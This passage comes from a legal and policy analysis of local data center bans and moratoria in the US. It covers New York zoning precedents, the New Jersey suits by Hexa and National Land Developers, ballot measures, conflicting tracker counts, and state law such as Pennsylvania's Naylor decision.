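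A developer could fairly point out that the key sentence in *Gernatt* is about natural resources. *Wallach* is also narrow, as Graffeo stressed, because the court decided only whether the state had taken away the towns' power to exclude drilling. But the developer would still have to explain why a town may refuse a quarry and not a data center.

A developer would have a stronger case against a town that prepared less than Dryden and Middlefield did. Both towns had studied drilling before they voted, and both had a plan or a declared policy of protecting their rural character. The court mentioned this when it called the bans reasonable. A council that banned data centers a few weeks after residents first heard of a proposal might have no similar study or policy to cite. A city that has approved warehouses for 20 years would also find it hard to argue that one more large windowless building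 would spoil its character, and would do better to rely on concerns about noise, water or power lines.

New York courts do hear claims of exclusionary zoning, but these claims grew out of housing cases. In *Berenson v. Town of New Castle* (Jasen, 1975), the Court of Appeals considered a challenge to a Westchester County suburb whose ordinance left out multifamily housing. A developer could ask the courts to extend those cases to data centers, perhaps by arguing that the region needs computing capacity as it needs apartments, but this looks unlikely to succeed. A town that bans apartments keeps out people who need somewhere to live, and *Gernatt* makes it hard to claim that industry deserves the same protection.

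Other states need not follow New York. *Wallach v. Town of Dryden and Local Control of Hydraulic Fracturing* (2014), a comment published by a Harvard law journal, noted that whether towns elsewhere can restrict fracking depends on each state's home rule decisions and natural resource laws. Natural resource laws are mostly irrelevant to data centers, which do not extract anything, so a town's power to ban them depends on home rule and any state doctrine on exclusion.

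### New Jersey's bans go to court

New Jersey judges may be the first who have to decide whether a town can ban data centers completely. According to Hayes, more than 25 municipalities in the state had bans in early August 2026, and at least a dozen others had proposed them. The existing bans covered about one in twenty of the state's 564 municipalities. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) listed Cherry Hill, Millville, Medford and Collingswood among the South Jersey towns that were considering or passing bans.

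Matthew Hale, a political scientist at Seton Hall University, told Hayes that the bans are on firm legal ground because New Jersey's Municipal Land Use Law gives so much control to local governments. The state government would rather regulate data centers than ban them. In May, Governor Mikie Sherrill announced a framework that covers grid costs, reporting of water and electricity use, community benefits and siting standards, according to McKillop (2026) in a law firm alert, *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit*. McKillop sees some tension between that policy and the local bans. But a governor's framework does not override a zoning ordinance, so a developer who argues that state policy preempts a ban needs a statute to support the claim.

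Data centers are still being built elsewhere in New Jersey. In Vineland, the first phase of a planned 300-megawatt AI campus was under construction in August, according to *New Jersey Data Centers at a Crossroads* (McKillop, 2026). A town with a ban could cite Vineland to show that the state as a whole has not shut out the industry.

#### Andover Township

National Land Developers sued Andover Township, in rural northwest New Jersey, on July 10, 2026. The township had first moved to rezone an industrial site for a data center. Residents objected, and videos of them berating the township committee spread on social media. The developer alleges that the township introduced operating standards for data centers, then replaced them with a ban within days. It calls the reversal arbitrary and says it "does not constitute sound planning".

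Mayor Tom Walsh told Hayes that he felt very good about the township's position, and that all the money in the world was not worth the divisiveness if a project made that many people scream. Many bans came about because of this kind of opposition, and the developer's lawyers will probably quote his remark. McKillop acknowledges that elected officials may change their minds when voters object, but he advises them to record planning reasons as well as public anger. Andover would be safer if its record also included a planning concern such as the local water supply.

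The Andover suit asks a state court to overturn the ordinance, so the court could decide directly whether a New Jersey township may adopt such an ordinance. The suit was still at an early stage in August, when Walsh guessed it might take six months or a year.

#### Monroe Township

The other case began in Monroe Township, about 20 miles southeast of Philadelphia, and involves much more money. Monroe had adopted special land use rules, called a redevelopment plan, for 159 acres along the Black Horse Pike that it wanted rebuilt. In March 2025 it amended the plan to allow data centers. Hexa Builders, a Princeton developer, applied that September to build two warehouses totaling roughly 1.6 million square feet. The planning board approved them on January 8, 2026, after many residents had spoken against a data center on the site.

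The council then asked the planning board to write standards for data centers on noise, emissions, water, lighting and other effects. The board did so, and the council put a draft ordinance on its March 11 agenda but then removed it. Two weeks later the council introduced an ordinance to remove data centers from the redevelopment plan. On April 8 it introduced another to ban them in every district. Hexa applied the same day to turn one of its approved warehouses into a data center. The council adopted both ordinances on April 22, and on May 12, the day before they took effect, the planning board found Hexa's application incomplete.

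Hexa sued on June 5. Its complaint has 20 counts, each seeking more than $300 million for the loss of the site's use as a data center. In some counts, Hexa argues under the federal Constitution that the township denied it equal protection by treating its plan differently from warehouses and other facilities that use a lot of water, and that the township impaired contracts. Others are more ordinary zoning claims under New Jersey law that the council acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers under the Municipal Land Use Law and failed to give proper notice. McKillop's summary of the counts includes no separate claim that every New Jersey town must make room for every lawful use, so Hexa could win without establishing a rule like Pennsylvania's.

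Monroe moved the case to the federal court in Camden in July, as a defendant can when a complaint raises federal claims. On July 28 its lawyer asked Judge Edward Kiel for permission to file a motion to dismiss. The township says that this is an ordinary local zoning dispute and that data centers differ from warehouses in their demands for power and cooling. It also has a technical defense that could defeat seven of the counts. The site lies in the Pinelands, a protected region where a planning board may not call an application complete without a certificate from the regional authorities. Hexa never got a new certificate for the data center. It replies that it did not need one because it had already applied for the warehouses.

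Hexa can challenge two clauses of Monroe's ordinance even if towns may ban data centers. Under one, no earlier approval gives anyone a right to establish a data center. The other makes it a violation even to apply for one, which is hard to justify because a council can refuse an application without punishing the applicant. A judge might well strike such a clause and keep the ban. The trial court in the Dryden case similarly upheld the drilling ban but struck a provision that purported to cancel state and federal permits.

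### The claim that a data center is protected speech

Hexa also argues under the First Amendment that a total ban on data centers burdens protected speech because they support electronic communication. Janoski (2026), in *Developer challenges Gloucester County data center ban on free-speech grounds*, called the argument novel. It could help Hexa because courts review restrictions on speech much more closely than restrictions on industrial buildings, where they defer heavily to the council. If a court reviewed the ban as a restriction on speech, the township would need much stronger evidence to justify it.

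The free-speech argument has some basis. People speak and publish through data centers, and a town that banned every bookshop or theater would have a serious First Amendment problem. But selling books and staging plays are themselves expression, while running a data center supports other people's expression, as a power station or paper mill does, along with things like payroll records and weather forecasts. Monroe's lawyer made a related point in his July letter, that the ordinance regulates whether someone may build and operate a physical facility and does not target any speaker or message.

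On November 10, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that sues technology companies over harms from their products, gave the judge a fuller reply in an amicus brief, a filing from people who are not parties to the case. It filed the brief with a group of law professors and nonprofits. They argue that building and operating a data center is not expressive activity, that a data center is not a medium of communication, and that AI output is not automatically speech. If Hexa were right, they say, ordinary zoning for warehouses and power plants would also have to pass First Amendment review. According to EPIC, a privacy group that joined the brief, the other signatories included the Pinelands Alliance and the Institute for Local Self-Reliance.

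The signatories oppose the industry's expansion, and Tech Justice Law's press release is heated, but their warning about ordinary zoning is strong. Hexa would have to explain why its theory covers data centers but not the substations that power them or the factories that make their chips. The brief's argument does not depend on its claim about AI output. Even if everything a chatbot writes were protected speech, Monroe's residents and everyone else could still use chatbots that run on servers elsewhere.

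Hexa might have a better First Amendment claim against the clause that punishes applications, because the amendment also protects the right to petition the government. If Hexa won that claim, the court would probably strike down only that clause.

In mid-November the federal case was still undecided. Hexa had asked the judge to send most of its state-law claims back to the New Jersey courts, according to McKillop, and Monroe had said it would ask him to decline to hear those claims if he dismissed the federal ones. Both sides seem ready to let a state judge handle the zoning questions. The federal court may resolve the speech theory without deciding whether New Jersey towns can ban data centers.

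### Bans by popular vote

Voters have been even more hostile to data centers than their councils. On November 3, 2026, they took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. They approved 27 that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped projects, Giella reported, citing a count by the election website Ballotpedia. Not all of the 27 were bans, and a measure that only expresses opposition is not binding. Before the vote, Law360's *Where Data Center Bans Are On The Ballot* counted measures in about a dozen states, including proposed bans in 10 localities in one state.

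Some officials have tried to stop such votes in advance. Edgerton, Kansas, sued two residents who had brought a petition to block hyperscale development. Ledonne (2026) reported in September, in *Judge dismisses Edgerton, Kansas, lawsuit against citizens in data center debate*, that a judge had dismissed the suit.

A popular vote does little to change whether a ban is legal. Voters have only the powers that the state has given their town, and they cannot override an owner's rights under the state or federal constitution. A Pennsylvania township that could not ban data centers by ordinance could not ban them by popular vote either, even with 80 percent support. In a state where councils may ban an industry, voters probably can too, if state law lets them make zoning decisions directly.

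Even where a town may be able to ban data centers outright, doing so by petition could cause procedural problems. A zoning amendment normally goes through a planning board and a public hearing, and in Wisconsin it must be consistent with the comprehensive plan. A petition may skip some of these steps, and a developer could argue that the voters changed the zoning without following the state's rules. The result would depend on the state and the type of measure. An amendment to a city charter, the method used in Trenton, Ohio, differs in form from a zoning ordinance but has much the same effect on a landowner.

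A ban passed by popular vote also leaves less evidence of why the town needed it. The boards in Dryden and Middlefield had studies and hearings to show a court, but few voters write down their reasons. If a judge asks why the town needed a total ban, its lawyers will have to put together an explanation afterward. That may be enough where judges accept any plausible reason, but it would be a weak position in Pennsylvania, where the municipality has to justify the exclusion. A city council that expects voters to pass a ban could help its lawyers by commissioning a study before the election.

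The largest practical difference between a council ordinance and a ban that voters wrote into the charter may be how easily the city can settle a lawsuit. A council can usually repeal its own ordinance as part of a settlement, as the commissioners of Hill County, Texas, did with their moratorium. To settle over a charter ban, the council may first need the voters' approval. Developers who count on a nervous council giving in would then have to litigate to the end, and the city would have to pay to defend the ban throughout.

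### Woodford County, Kentucky

Elected officials, not voters, adopted the first permanent county ban on data centers in Kentucky. Woodford County's governing body, the fiscal court, passed it unanimously in September 2026, along with restrictions on landfills and large battery storage, according to Urbano (2026) in *Data Centers*, a weekly briefing on local regulation. At least eight other local governments around the country approved moratoriums the same week.

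Because Woodford is a county, not a city, a challenger would first ask what Kentucky has authorized counties to prohibit. Woodford's restrictions on landfills and batteries may help the county defend its ban a little, because they suggest a general policy on large facilities that rural residents find disruptive. A ban on data centers alone might look like a reaction to one proposal.

### How exposed a ban is, state by state

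A town in a state where an outright ban is legally risky can lower the risk without having to approve every project. Even in Pennsylvania, as the court accepted in *G.M.P. Land Co. v. Board of Supervisors*, an ordinance does not exclude a use if it allows the use conditionally, by special exception. The table ranks seven states from most to least risky. The rankings are estimates, because no court in these states is known to have ruled on whether a municipality may ban data centers completely.

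| State | Risk that a court strikes down a total ban | Main reason | Court ruling on a total data center ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | High | The state constitution requires the municipality to justify excluding a lawful use | None known |
| Michigan | High if the developer proves need and a suitable site | A statute forbids total prohibition of a needed use | None known; Saline Township settled |
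| New Jersey | Uncertain | Towns have wide zoning power, but developers are attacking sudden reversals | None known; Monroe case pending in November 2026 |
| Kentucky | Uncertain | Nobody has tested the county's power to ban | None known |
| Ohio | Uncertain | The Trenton suit depends mainly on permits the developer already held | None known |
| Wisconsin | Fairly low | Boardman Clark advises that zoning can prohibit data centers | None known |
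| New York | Low | The highest court upheld town-wide bans on mining and gas drilling | None known |

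## Why towns chose temporary moratoria

Most local governments that acted against data centers in 2025 and 2026 stopped short of a ban. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Officials mostly wanted time to write standards.

Towns choose temporary moratoria partly out of legal caution. A developer will struggle to show that a town has permanently shut out a lawful use when the measure ends in twelve months, because the town can answer that it hasn't yet decided where data centers belong. Minnesota law is unusually clear on this point. A draft ordinance from the City of Hastings cites a state statute under which a city that is conducting a study may "regulate, restrict, or prohibit" any use in all or part of its territory. Hastings could therefore temporarily bar data centers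 citywide without having to defend a permanent ban. Lordstown, Ohio, replaced a ban with a moratorium. Pennsylvania townships face the greatest legal risk from a ban, but they can't choose an ordinary moratorium instead because the state doesn't allow it.

### Stopping the rush to file

While a council debates new rules, the old ones still apply, including any that allow data centers by right. Inver Grove Heights, a suburb of St. Paul, Minnesota, faced this problem when Fortress Investment Group proposed a data center on a former factory site. Jason Ziemer, the city's community development director, told the Star Tribune that developers who meet the minimum standards "have a right to proceed", according to Hoodline's *Inver Grove Heights slams brakes on data center plan* (2026). The council voted 3 to 2 for a one-year moratorium. Fortress said its project was nothing like the "mega data centers"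 appearing elsewhere in the state, according to CBS News' *Inver Grove Heights officials approve 1-year moratorium on data centers*.

Announcing stricter rules in advance can make the problem worse, because it gives developers a reason to apply before the rules take effect. A pause removes that incentive if it covers every application a developer might need. The moratorium in Edmond, Oklahoma, stops the city from accepting rezoning and building permit applications for data centers, including applications to expand existing ones. On November 9, 2026, the council voted 5–0 to extend it until June 30, 2027, saying that the city needed more time to assess possible regulations (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

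Some places now adopt moratoria before anyone has applied, which Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), from a group that tracks political risks to projects, described as a new phase. Carver, Minnesota, had no active proposal when it adopted its pause, but it noted that data centers could be built on land it might annex later, according to *Minnesota Moratoria*, an online inventory. Carver's timing makes its planning purpose easier to believe than that of Inver Grove Heights, and no developer can complain that Carver singled it out.

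### Eagan's year of study

Eagan, another suburb of St. Paul, unanimously adopted Minnesota's first data center moratorium on February 17, 2026. Its stated purpose is for city staff to study data centers' long-term effects on infrastructure, energy and water use, noise, changing design standards, and how data centers fit into the zoning code. City administrator Dianne Miller said in the City of Eagan's *Eagan establishes data center moratorium* that staff and any consultants will then recommend "reasonable restrictions on the operation of data centers". That wording suggests the city is planning to regulate data centers rather than ban them.

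Mayor Mike Maguire said Eagan needed the delay to sort out "what the reality is of a larger data center in Minnesota" as opposed to Virginia or Georgia (MPR News, *Eagan places 1-year pause on new data center developments*, 2026). The question is reasonable because much of the public evidence about large data centers comes from warmer states, and a cold climate could change how much water and power the cooling uses.

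The pause also covers only new data centers that would be within 500 feet of homes or use more than 20 megawatts. It lasts until February 17, 2027, unless the council ends it sooner. Eagan had already approved data centers of 12 and 5 megawatts, and developers can still propose projects of that size away from homes. Apart from projects close to homes, the council paused only the kind it had no experience with.

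Eagan's moratorium has a clear purpose, but Eagan Capital, which owns a data center in the city, has sued over it. According to FOX 9's *Eagan data center moratorium*, the company argues that the city lacks the necessary authority, and the dispute also raises the question of local control over electricity. The city says it had refused the company an interim use permit in May, after staff found trailer-mounted chillers running without the required permits. The city told MPR News that it would "vigorously defend" the moratorium (*Data centers in Minnesota*, 2026).

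Other cities have similar questions. An interim ordinance from Elko New Market, also in Minnesota, finds an "emergent and immediate need" to study data centers and names electricity, water, light and noise as possible effects on neighbors. In Memphis, Tennessee, a draft ordinance lists the backup generators, substations, battery storage and cooling equipment that a large data center may need.

Bommarito found that local governments' most common reason for a moratorium was the lack of a zoning category that fit data centers. A data center can use up to 50 times as much electricity per square foot as a typical commercial building, and its cooling equipment and generators can produce a continuous 75 to 85 decibels outdoors. A very large one may employ only 50 to 150 permanent workers. A code written for warehouses will therefore have the wrong rules for noise and power, and probably for parking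 too.

### A fast answer to angry residents

Residents were often angry well before planners were ready. In a Gallup poll in early March 2026, seven in ten people opposed building AI data centers in their area, and 48 percent were strongly opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026). In Georgia, nearly 900 people came to one hearing in Monroe County, and about 1,750 signed a petition against a single project in Coweta County. Bommarito concludes that councils have been responding to demands like these rather than acting on their own initiative.

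Permanent rules require drafts, hearings and usually a consultant, but a council facing a full meeting room wants something it can pass soon. A pause also lets members who disagree about data centers vote for the same text. In May 2026, for example, the Minneapolis City Council considered a one-year moratorium but compromised on six months and exempted downtown projects with less than 350,000 square feet of new or expanded space. Council member Elliott Payne called the shorter pause "a practical move" while the city wrote permanent rules. Elizabeth Shaffer, who voted no, preferred it to the one-year version but said it still signaled that Minneapolis was "closed for business" (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council imposes six-month halt on data centers*, 2026).

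A moratorium passed quickly is open to legal challenge if public anger is the only reason on record. The developer of a huge project in Imperial County, California, argues that opposition alone can't justify an emergency pause there, according to WilmerHale. Councils that vote under public pressure would be wise to write down what they intend to find out during the pause.

### How many pauses there are

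Monthly adoptions of local data center moratoria grew slowly at first and then very fast, from 8 in June 2025 to 173 in June 2026, according to Davis and Olson's *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026), which uses Bommarito's updated data. Among the 154 moratorium texts in Bommarito's April survey that gave a numerical length, the median was 365 days.

There is no agreed total. Bommarito's April figure of 222 measures is the best documented. About 207 mention data centers, and the rest cover only uses such as solar farms or battery storage. His summary describes all 222 as enacted, but his website lists 148 as in force, 24 as pending or proposed, and 50 as replaced, expired or rescinded.

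Later counts differ even more. The lowest is in McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers. The highest is in Adhikari's *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (2026), published by GatherGov, a company that monitors local government meetings, agendas and minutes. Three other counts fall between them. One is the dashboard in *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble*, published by Interconnected, a newsletter whose author began tracking moratoria as an investment risk. The other two are by news organizations. The Information compiled its count from legal documents and local news, according to Stockton's *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide* (2026). The Scripps News count appeared in ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

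| Count reported by | Date (2026) | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito | April | 222 | Measures on data centers, renewables and storage, including proposed and ended ones |
| Stockton | July | Over 500 | Local bans, compiled by The Information |
| Interconnected | August | 183 | Moratoria on the dashboard, two of them statewide |
| McGuireWoods | August | More than 100 | Local governments with bans or restrictions |
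| Adhikari | September | 632 | Jurisdictions found through meeting records |
| ABC 10 News San Diego | Early October | Nearly 500 | Communities with a moratorium or a ban |
| Davis and Olson | October 31 | More than 300 | Local moratoria |

The counts differ largely because trackers include different things. Some combine permanent bans with temporary pauses. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) did this in its late-June count of more than 300 measures since 2023. Others include proposals. The National League of Cities' tracker found at least ten jurisdictions each in Illinois and North Carolina that had "at the very least proposed" a moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Trackers may also differ in whether they remove expired pauses and whether they count extensions separately.

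A tracker's results also depend on its sources. A rural township's pause may appear only in its minutes, so a search of meeting records will find measures that a news search misses. It may also pick up votes that never took effect. Lists also go out of date quickly. In Georgia, Bommarito listed 24 moratoria in April, and by August researchers at Georgia Tech had found almost 40 local governments with one.

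The newest total, "more than 300", looks too low. Adding the 173 moratoria of June 2026 to Bommarito's April inventory gives almost 400, although some of the April measures were only proposals. That sum leaves out May and the later summer months. A better estimate is that around 500 communities had a pause or a ban at some point by the autumn of 2026. Fewer must have a pause in force on any given day.

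### How much construction they have delayed

Local moratoria seem to have delayed very few data centers so far. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models the chip and data center industries, estimated that more than 300 of them were likely to delay only three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those projects total about 2.3 gigawatts, or 11 percent of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in areas with a moratorium. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to come online nationwide in 2027.

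The figure updates SemiAnalysis's September study, which put the delayed capacity at 1.5 of about 20 gigawatts. The firm examined each planned project inside a restricted area and judged whether the pause would delay it. Usually it would not, because the pause didn't apply to the site, didn't cover the permit the project still needed, or would end before the developer needed that permit. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) recalled in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that most of the exposed capacity already had legal protection or needed the affected approval only after the pause expired.

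The estimate is a forecast of delays to projects that developers still plan to build, so it doesn't cover the total effect of moratoria. In Howell Township, Michigan, a proposed $1 billion campus backed by Meta prompted a six-month moratorium, and the developer later withdrew its rezoning request. A count of delayed projects would presumably leave out that campus, and it can't include projects that developers never proposed because of a moratorium. The October figure also excludes the freeze on environmental permits that Texas imposed in September.

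It also applies more to 2027 than to later years. About three quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 largest states was already under construction, so a new local pause could have little effect on it. Barkin and colleagues expect another 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, most of it not yet under construction. Local pauses that developers could wait out in 2026 may affect those projects more, particularly if councils keep extending the pauses.

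Two other figures can mislead readers about the effect of local moratoria. McGuireWoods wrote in August 2026 that local bans and restrictions were blocking or delaying an estimated $64 billion in projects. Bommarito traces that figure to a Data Center Watch estimate from early 2025, before most moratoria existed, so it can't measure their effect. In November, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips, partly because of delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US data centers, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). But projects also wait for state permits, power and equipment. In New York, for example, the governor's July order pausing environmental permits for large data centers had alone delayed nearly 1 gigawatt.

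A moratorium prompted by one alarming proposal may come too late to stop that proposal and mostly affects whoever applies next, which is awkward for residents. Its limited effect helps the town's lawyers, however, because a measure that leaves most planned projects on schedule is hard to describe as a de facto ban.

### What came after the pause

Mason, Michigan, adopted a 90-day moratorium but lifted it after less than five weeks, when it created a "Technology Innovation" zoning district. The checklist that Hill County, Texas, adopted under pressure from a lawsuit also left developers a route to approval.

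Elsewhere the new rules are tighter. WilmerHale reports that many jurisdictions rescind their moratoria or let them lapse once they adopt permanent standards, such as setbacks and noise limits. A project may then cost more or need a different site, but it can go ahead.

Groton, Connecticut, followed its pause with its 12,500-square-foot limit, about a fifth the size of the smaller of Eagan's two new data centers. Monterey Park, just east of Los Angeles, moved from a pause to a complete and permanent ban, which 88 percent of voters approved, according to McGuireWoods.

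More California cities may follow. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reports at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans that local governments in the state had passed or proposed since June.

A council that pauses to study data centers can't promise developers a favorable result, and it doesn't have to. Still, developers' lawyers will be more likely to argue that a pause is the first step toward a ban because of Monterey Park's history. That argument is unfair to places like Mason, but it is harder to dismiss where officials have said from the start that they want no data centers.

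### Whether towns use the time to study

Lawyers for developers make the sharper complaint that few towns study anything once the pause begins. Cuddy & Feder's charge of "indefinite bans" in New York is one version. The texts of the moratoria give the critics some support, since more than a third of those Bommarito examined don't state an intent to study, though such a statement is easy to include. A council that means to study a subject normally names who will do it and sets a deadline. Even Bommarito, who wrote a model moratorium for local officials, warns that "we needed more time" amounts to an admission of inaction.

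Towns can reasonably reply that a township with two part-time planners doesn't need original research on turbine noise or aquifers, because it can borrow most of what it needs from places that have already written rules. Mason's five weeks suggest that useful work can be done quickly, and Eagan named its topics on the day it voted. Most pauses are also too recent to judge. A one-year moratorium adopted in June 2026, the busiest month for which Davis and Olson give a figure, won't expire until mid-2027.

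Probably few towns finished a study, but this is a guess because nobody seems to have counted. The best evidence will be what towns can show from the first year of a moratorium when they ask for a second.

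## Where the power to impose a moratorium comes from

A local government's power to adopt a moratorium depends on its state. Some states expressly authorize moratoria by statute. In most of the others, towns rely on their general zoning or police power, which courts may not accept as sufficient. The highest courts of Pennsylvania and Virginia did not accept it, and a few legislatures have taken away the power to adopt moratoria, either on development in general or on data centers alone.

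| Source of the power | Main examples | What a local government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Express | Minnesota, Wisconsin, New Hampshire | Adopt a pause that meets the statute's conditions |
| Implied | New York, Connecticut, Georgia | Adopt a reasonable pause and defend its authority if a developer sues |
| None | Pennsylvania, Virginia, Texas counties | Change whatever permanent rules state law lets it make |
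| Removed | New Jersey, West Virginia | Very little, apart from narrow exceptions |

### Statutes that name the power

The Minnesota statute that Hastings cited in its draft ordinance lets a city halt uses, development and subdivisions for up to a year, according to Columbia Law School. A developer can hardly argue that Minnesota cities lack the power to impose a moratorium, though it can still argue that a city skipped a step. Eagan Capital, which says that Eagan lacked authority for its pause, will probably need to show that the city failed to meet one of the statute's conditions, or that the state alone controls some part of what the city did.

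Wisconsin also authorizes moratoria by statute, provided the municipality ties the pause to a comprehensive plan it has adopted or is preparing. Madison's council used the statute in January 2026, when it voted unanimously for a one-year pause on data center approvals. County boards cannot use the statute. Bommarito thinks counties keep some power to impose moratoria that do not concern development, but a pause on data centers plainly concerns development. This leaves a gap in towns that rely on county zoning, because the county cannot use the statute and the town has no zoning of its own to pause.

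New Hampshire's statute covers building permits, subdivisions and site plans. The planning board must first recommend the moratorium, and the town must show "unusual circumstances" that affect its ability to provide adequate services. A data center that would overload the town's water system fits those words much better than one that would only be noisy. A 2025 bill, SB 163, would repeal the statute, which has become part of a conflict between local control and the state's housing policy.

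Bommarito's 50-state survey is the most detailed list of these laws, but he prepared it with AI research and drafting tools, and it needs checking. He counts 13 states with express moratorium statutes in one place and at least 18 in another. The higher figure also includes Arizona, Idaho, Montana, Texas and Utah, whose laws provide for interim zoning or mention moratorium procedures in less detail.

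Neither number is a reliable count of the states where a town can pause data centers. Indiana is one of the 13, and the survey's text names five counties there with data center pauses when discussing the state's 2025 statute. But the survey's table lists that statute as covering only electricity generation. If that is right, the counties need some other authority. Kentucky's statute works only while a planning commission is finishing a comprehensive plan, and the survey's text ties Rhode Island's to a newly adopted plan. Excluding these three states leaves about ten with a statute that readily suits a data center pause.

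### Reading the power into general zoning law

The best-reasoned decision for implied power is the Connecticut Supreme Court's *Arnold Bernhard & Co. v. Planning & Zoning Commission* (1984). The company wanted to build a 45,000-square-foot office building on land it owned in a Westport business district. In July 1978 the town's planning and zoning commission stopped accepting applications for business development on 14 acres that included the site. Before the nine-month pause ended, the commission proposed new zoning that would limit office buildings there to 20,000 square feet. The company had already sued, and the trial court held that the zoning statute gave the commission no power to adopt a moratorium.

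The state supreme court reversed that ruling. Connecticut towns have only the powers that the state grants them and those necessary to exercise them, which is close to Dillon's Rule. But the zoning statute gives commissions broad authority over the use of land, and Justice Peters thought the trial court had read it too narrowly. She pointed out that the commission could have used the same procedure to rezone the area permanently for homes only. A temporary halt to business development that still allowed housing was a milder measure.

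A town that relied on this decision to pause data centers everywhere would be extending it a little, because Westport's pause covered only part of one district. The town would also have to give notice and hold a hearing, as Westport's commission did. The same court had earlier rejected a moratorium that a commission adopted without doing so. According to Bommarito, only the zoning commission can impose a moratorium in Connecticut, so a town council could not.

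New York towns have relied on implied power for longer. Bommarito cites *Hasco Electric Corp. v. Dassler*, a 1955 decision that let local legislatures prevent construction for a reasonable time while they prepared new rules. He attributes it to the state's Supreme Court, which in New York is a trial court. In a 1989 opinion, the state attorney general likewise treated a reasonable moratorium as presumptively valid while a town prepares a zoning plan. The decisions about the long moratoria in Gardiner and Stanford are probably better evidence of the power, because the judges would hardly have needed to consider length if towns could not adopt moratoria.

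Georgia has no moratorium statute, so its cities and counties rely on their police power and the state's Zoning Procedures Law. According to Bommarito, courts there ask whether the public interest requires the moratorium and whether it is "not unduly oppressive upon individuals". Some of Georgia's many moratoria may be unlawful, because judges review one only when a developer challenges it.

The legal authority is even weaker in Michigan, where at least 34 communities had paused data centers by April 2026. The state's zoning act never uses the word "moratorium". A Michigan court said in 1983 that moratoria "may be permissible under certain circumstances", but that gives little support to a township, which has only the powers the legislature grants. Michigan State University's advisory service tells local governments never to adopt a moratorium without an experienced land use lawyer.

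### Pennsylvania: a power to zone is not a power to suspend zoning

Hellam Township, in York County, Pennsylvania, had spent about five years on a new comprehensive plan when the pace of development rose sharply. In July 1995 its supervisors halted most new residential subdivisions for a year, and later extended the halt by two months. Three landowners submitted plans in August 1996, about two weeks before the new rules took effect. The zoning officer rejected them, partly because of the moratorium, and two lower courts sided with the township.

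In *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001), a majority of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the township had no power to adopt its moratorium. A Pennsylvania municipality has only the powers the legislature grants it, expressly or by necessary implication. Both sides agreed that the state's planning code did not expressly authorize moratoria, so the township had to show that its power to zone included the power to stop development while it rewrote its zoning.

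Zappala observed that, in practice, the moratorium suspended a valid ordinance until the township had a replacement ready. He held that a power to enact zoning does not necessarily include a power to suspend it "to the prejudice of a land owner". He noted that the planning code expressly authorizes the municipal curative amendment procedure but does not mention moratoria.

He also relied on two older cases. In 1949 the court had told Harrisburg that if it wanted the power to adopt interim zoning, it should ask the legislature. In 1971 it had warned municipalities that they could not declare "time out" and stop all development. By 2001 the legislature had still not granted the power. Zappala knew that many other states allowed moratoria without an express statute, but he thought those decisions rested on each state's own law. The court ordered Hellam to review the landowners' plans under the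 old rules.

Justice Newman, the only dissenter, gave the best answer to this reasoning. She argued that Hellam had not suspended its zoning, and that it could have left the landowners in the same position by rezoning the land to exclude new housing and amending the ordinance again 13 months later. She took the argument from a Massachusetts decision that Connecticut's court had also relied on. Newman added that the planning code allows zoning provisions necessary to carry out its purposes, and that announcing stricter rules without a moratorium invites an immediate flood of applications.

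Newman's argument is persuasive for Hellam, but it is weaker for a Pennsylvania township that wants to pause data centers throughout its territory. It depends on the township having the power to do permanently what the moratorium does temporarily, and Pennsylvania's rule against exclusion normally prevents a township from permanently banning data centers everywhere within its borders. Her argument would better support a pause in one district, like Westport's.

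### What Pennsylvania townships do instead

Because Pennsylvania townships cannot pause or exclude data centers, many now look to the curative amendment procedure that Montgomery Township used. The procedure suits a township whose code never mentions data centers, because it can honestly declare its ordinance defective. A township that already allows them by right in an industrial zone has no such defect to declare, so it may have to amend its rules in the ordinary way while developers keep applying under the old ones.

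In the meantime, townships can make limited use of the pending ordinance doctrine, which lets a municipality refuse a building permit for a use that a proposed zoning change would prohibit. The municipality must have advertised a public meeting on the change and released the text before the developer applied. But as Zappala noted, the doctrine does not cover subdivision or land development plans, and a data center campus would normally need approval of such a plan. Bommarito also mentions that a municipality can deny permits where public facilities are inadequate. That could justify refusing a particular project that the local sewers or roads cannot serve, but not a general halt.

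A municipality's main task is therefore to decide where data centers may go and on what conditions. Moosic Borough's *Purpose of Municipal Zoning* (2026), a guide from a town near Scranton, explains that a municipality must also provide its "fair share" of a use, meaning enough land for its portion of the demand in the area. Most fair-share challenges concern housing, but developers of other uses can bring them too. A township that allows data centers on one small parcel might defeat a claim that it excludes them entirely and still face a fair-share challenge. It isn't obvious how a judge would calculate one township's share of the demand for data centers, since they can serve customers anywhere.

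### Virginia, and how Loudoun County ended by-right approval

Fairfax County, a suburb of Washington, adopted an interim ordinance in January 1974 because it feared that landowners would rush to build before its new zoning was ready. The county stopped accepting site plans, preliminary subdivision plats (maps dividing land into lots), and applications for special permits and rezonings until mid-1975. Evidence at trial didn't support its fear. The public had known since February 1973 that a freeze was possible, yet filings of site plans and plats did not rise significantly in the following 11 months. This slightly weakens the usual argument that moratoria are needed to prevent a rush to build, though today's data center developers probably watch local zoning more closely than builders did in 1973.

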